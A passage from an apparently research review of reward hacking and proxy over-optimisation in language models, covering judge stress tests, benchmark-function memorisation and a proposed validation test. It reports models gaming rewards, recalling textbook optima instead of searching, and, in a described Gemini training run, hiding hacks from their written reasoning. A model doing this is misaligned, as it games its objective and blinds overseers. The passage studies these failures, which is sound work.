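| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

A stress test that reformats responses will miss an invented citation, because the citation is still false and convinces the judge just as well in the new format. A generated testbed could make such a test look more effective than it is, because the designer who plants the error also knows what to perturb.

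The paper's headline figures for language models, 74.2% precision (the share of flagged outputs that were hacks) and 78.6% recall (the share of hacks that were flagged), are for the best combination of task and judge. Across all 1,200 outputs, the figures are 71.7% and 75.2%. Precision depends on how common hacks are, and they made up about 17% of these outputs. If they made up 1%, the same recall and the reported false-alarm rate of 6.2% would give a precision of 11%. Most flagged outputs could therefore be false alarms early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

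### Language models that recognise test functions

Standard test problems may fail when the optimiser is a language model. Their formulas and best solutions are in textbooks and public code, so the model may remember the answer instead of searching for it.

Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, measured this with five classic functions and a disguised twin of each. They made the twins by shuffling the variables, reversing some of them, raising each to a random power between 0.5 and 2, and rescaling the output. The optimisers saw only numerical inputs and scores, and had 120 evaluations. The table shows the average regret, the gap between the best value found and the true optimum, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and for Bayesian optimisation:

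| Function | Claude, original | Claude, disguised | Bayesian, original | Bayesian, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann, 3 variables | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Hartmann, 6 variables | 0.000002 | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
| Ackley, 5 variables | 0 | 0.35 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The increase was clearest on a fifth function, Rastrigin, where Claude's regret rose from 0 to 8.4 when the function was disguised. Each figure is an average of five runs, and for Ackley and the larger Hartmann function the standard error is about as large as Claude's regret on the disguised version. Claude still beat Bayesian optimisation on all the disguised functions, so memory doesn't explain all of its success.

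Some of the difference may not come from memory, because the original Ackley and Rastrigin functions have their optimum at the exact centre of the search range, which is a natural first guess. Shuffling and reversing the variables leave the optimum there, and only the random powers move it. But Hu and colleagues also read the model's reasoning and found that, on the original functions, the regret typically dropped by several orders of magnitude around the point where the model named the function.

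Disguising a well-known test function doesn't reliably stop an agent from recognising it. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) moved each optimum by up to a quarter of every variable's range, renamed the variables and hid the problem's name from their agent. The agent still identified Ackley in 10 of 10 runs, Hartmann in 4 of 10 and a constrained version of Hartmann in 3 of 10. It could not go straight to the optimum, but it used its knowledge of the function's shape to search faster.

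They therefore also used random functions, each the sum of 1,028 cosine waves with random weights, frequencies and phases. An agent with access to a Gaussian process did much better on these than one with only a command line. The functions have no textbook optimum for an agent to remember, but their construction doesn't give the experimenter a known optimum either.

A proxy could look safer than it is if the model optimising it recognises the underlying test function. Suppose an experimenter adds a narrow exploit to the Ackley function and asks a language model to maximise the result. A model that recognises Ackley may go straight to the textbook optimum without finding the exploit. The experimenter would see no over-optimisation, although an optimiser that relied on the proxy's scores might have over-optimised heavily.

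#### Whether generators solve the problem

Parameterised generators protect against memorised answers only if the experimenter changes the parameters that set the optimum. WFG5 with its standard settings offers no protection, because its distance variables are always optimal at 0.35 of their range and public code contains that number. Drawing a new optimal location for each variable would make the memorised number useless. GNBG and BONO-Bench can place their basins at random and still provide an exact or tightly bounded optimum, but the random cosine functions do not provide one. Ehrlich functions draw new motifs and forbidden pairs for each problem.

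A model may still recognise the generator. Take an Ehrlich function with two motifs of four tokens and a precision of 4. A score of 0.375 can only be 0.75 × 0.5, so a model that knew the formula could infer that it had three tokens of one motif and two of the other. This inference is legitimate, but real reward models offer no such clue. Generating new problems therefore stops a model from recalling the answers, but not from recalling how the problems are structured. An experimenter can estimate how much knowing the structure helps by running a conventional optimiser on the same problems and hiding the formula from the language model in only some of the runs.

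### What generated landscapes lack

In a vector problem, an error affects a region of the input space, whereas a reward model's errors are often tied to features that are meaningful in any answer, such as length. The models that Akter and colleagues trained learned to write answers that were 40% longer but contained no more information, to add headings and bullet points, and to hedge. Which features a model learns to exploit depends on the scorer. Gehrmann recounts that early text generators, rewarded for using the same words as a reference text, produced high-scoring text that was not fluent. Later metrics that compared meaning greatly reduced this problem.

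An exploit based on such a feature is also easier to learn, as with the LeetCode loophole, which worked on every problem. A designer could imitate this by generating many problems in which the same variable controls the exploit.

Language models also concentrate their samples on a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and that part differs from prompt to prompt. Uniform draws from a box have neither property. A generated problem can therefore predict correctly where the average true value peaks but be badly wrong about how far it falls afterwards. Suppose half the prompts have an exploit rate of 1 in 100 and the other half 1 in a million, with true values as in the narrow-exploit example. The average true value peaks at n = 14, exactly as a generated problem with the average exploit rate would predict. At n = 1,000 that problem would predict a value of 0.01, but the actual average is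 still 0.50 because the second half of the prompts is almost unharmed.

Judges also change, because developers retrain reward models and revise their guidelines, so the turning point moves during training. Akter and colleagues tested only fixed judges. For changing ones, they suggest running the stress test on a saved copy of the judge or tracking how the correlation changes between updates, but they have tried neither. Such experiments could start with simulated decision makers whose preferences drift.

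#### Optimisers that change what the measure can see

In a generated problem, the experimenter can calculate the true objective whatever the optimiser does, but in practice training can change the evidence that people use to judge a model. For example, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

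Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

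If the number of hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, an increase of about a quarter. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only open hacks would have seen a 10% improvement, and someone who counted words would have seen a much larger one.

A designer can build a simple version of this into a testbed by giving each solution a visible label. Suppose 90% of the starting policy's solutions are honest, 8.88% are open hacks and 1.12% are silent hacks. Honest solutions and open hacks have a proxy value of 0, because a penalty cancels the gain from an open hack. Silent hacks have a proxy value of 1. With a KL penalty of weight 0.5, the best policy produces 8.3% open hacks and 7.7% silent ones. Total hacking rises from 10% to 16%, while the visible part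 falls slightly. The designer has to know in advance that a label can be hidden, but a language model may find ways to hide evidence that nobody has thought of.

### A decisive test

The strongest test of a generator would be to fit it to a real pair of reward models and see whether it predicts what happens under optimisation. It would have four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the starting policy, and score them with both a proxy and a gold reward model.
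2. Set the generator's error to match these scores. The settings would include the correlation between proxy and gold, the spread of the error at each level of gold score, and the frequency and height of any exploits.
3. Predict the turning point, the gold score there and the later loss, and publish the predictions.
4. Run best-of-n selection with fresh samples up to n = 60,000 and compare.

The first step would take about 56 hours on one A100 processor, and the last would take more than 3,000 hours, based on the computing time that Coste and colleagues reported.

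Predictions for n up to 1,000 would prove little, because the first million answers already contain the result. If N answers to a prompt are ranked by proxy score from lowest to highest, the answer at rank i is the best of n randomly chosen ones with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the best-of-n curve without any generator. The estimate gets noisier as n grows, and at n = 1,000 it rests on a single answer per prompt. The generator has to show its worth beyond that point.

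If the reward model's error is a narrow exploit, the generator will probably fail to predict turning points that resampling cannot find. Even if the same exploit works on every prompt, a million answers have a 95% chance of including it only if it occurs at a rate of at least 3 in a million, which puts the turning point at about n = 580 or earlier. Resampling would find that turning point anyway, and neither method can predict a later one from an exploit that never appeared in the data. The generator has a better chance with smooth errors, such as a larger spread among bad answers, because ordinary samples contain information about the spread.

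The predictions should also be compared with those of a simpler method, which fits Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the results up to n = 1,000 and extends it. If the two methods were equally good, the generator would come closer on at least nine of ten pairs of reward models only about 1% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a result. Some pairs should have no turning point in the measured range, so that a method that always predicts one is penalised.

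Reinforcement learning would be a harder second stage. The fitted generator predicts the result for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, but real training may not reach that policy. If the predictions held for best-of-n but failed for reinforcement learning, the generator would have described the error correctly but not how training explores. The same runs could test whether the generator ranks remedies correctly. With four remedies, a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole ranking right, so this test would also need several pairs.

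A gold model also makes errors, so the last step should be a human evaluation. People would only need to compare answers selected at the predicted turning point with answers selected at n = 60,000, and about 2,400 comparisons would be enough. If they preferred the answers selected at n = 60,000, the gold model's turning point would be an artefact of its errors, even if the generator had predicted it accurately.
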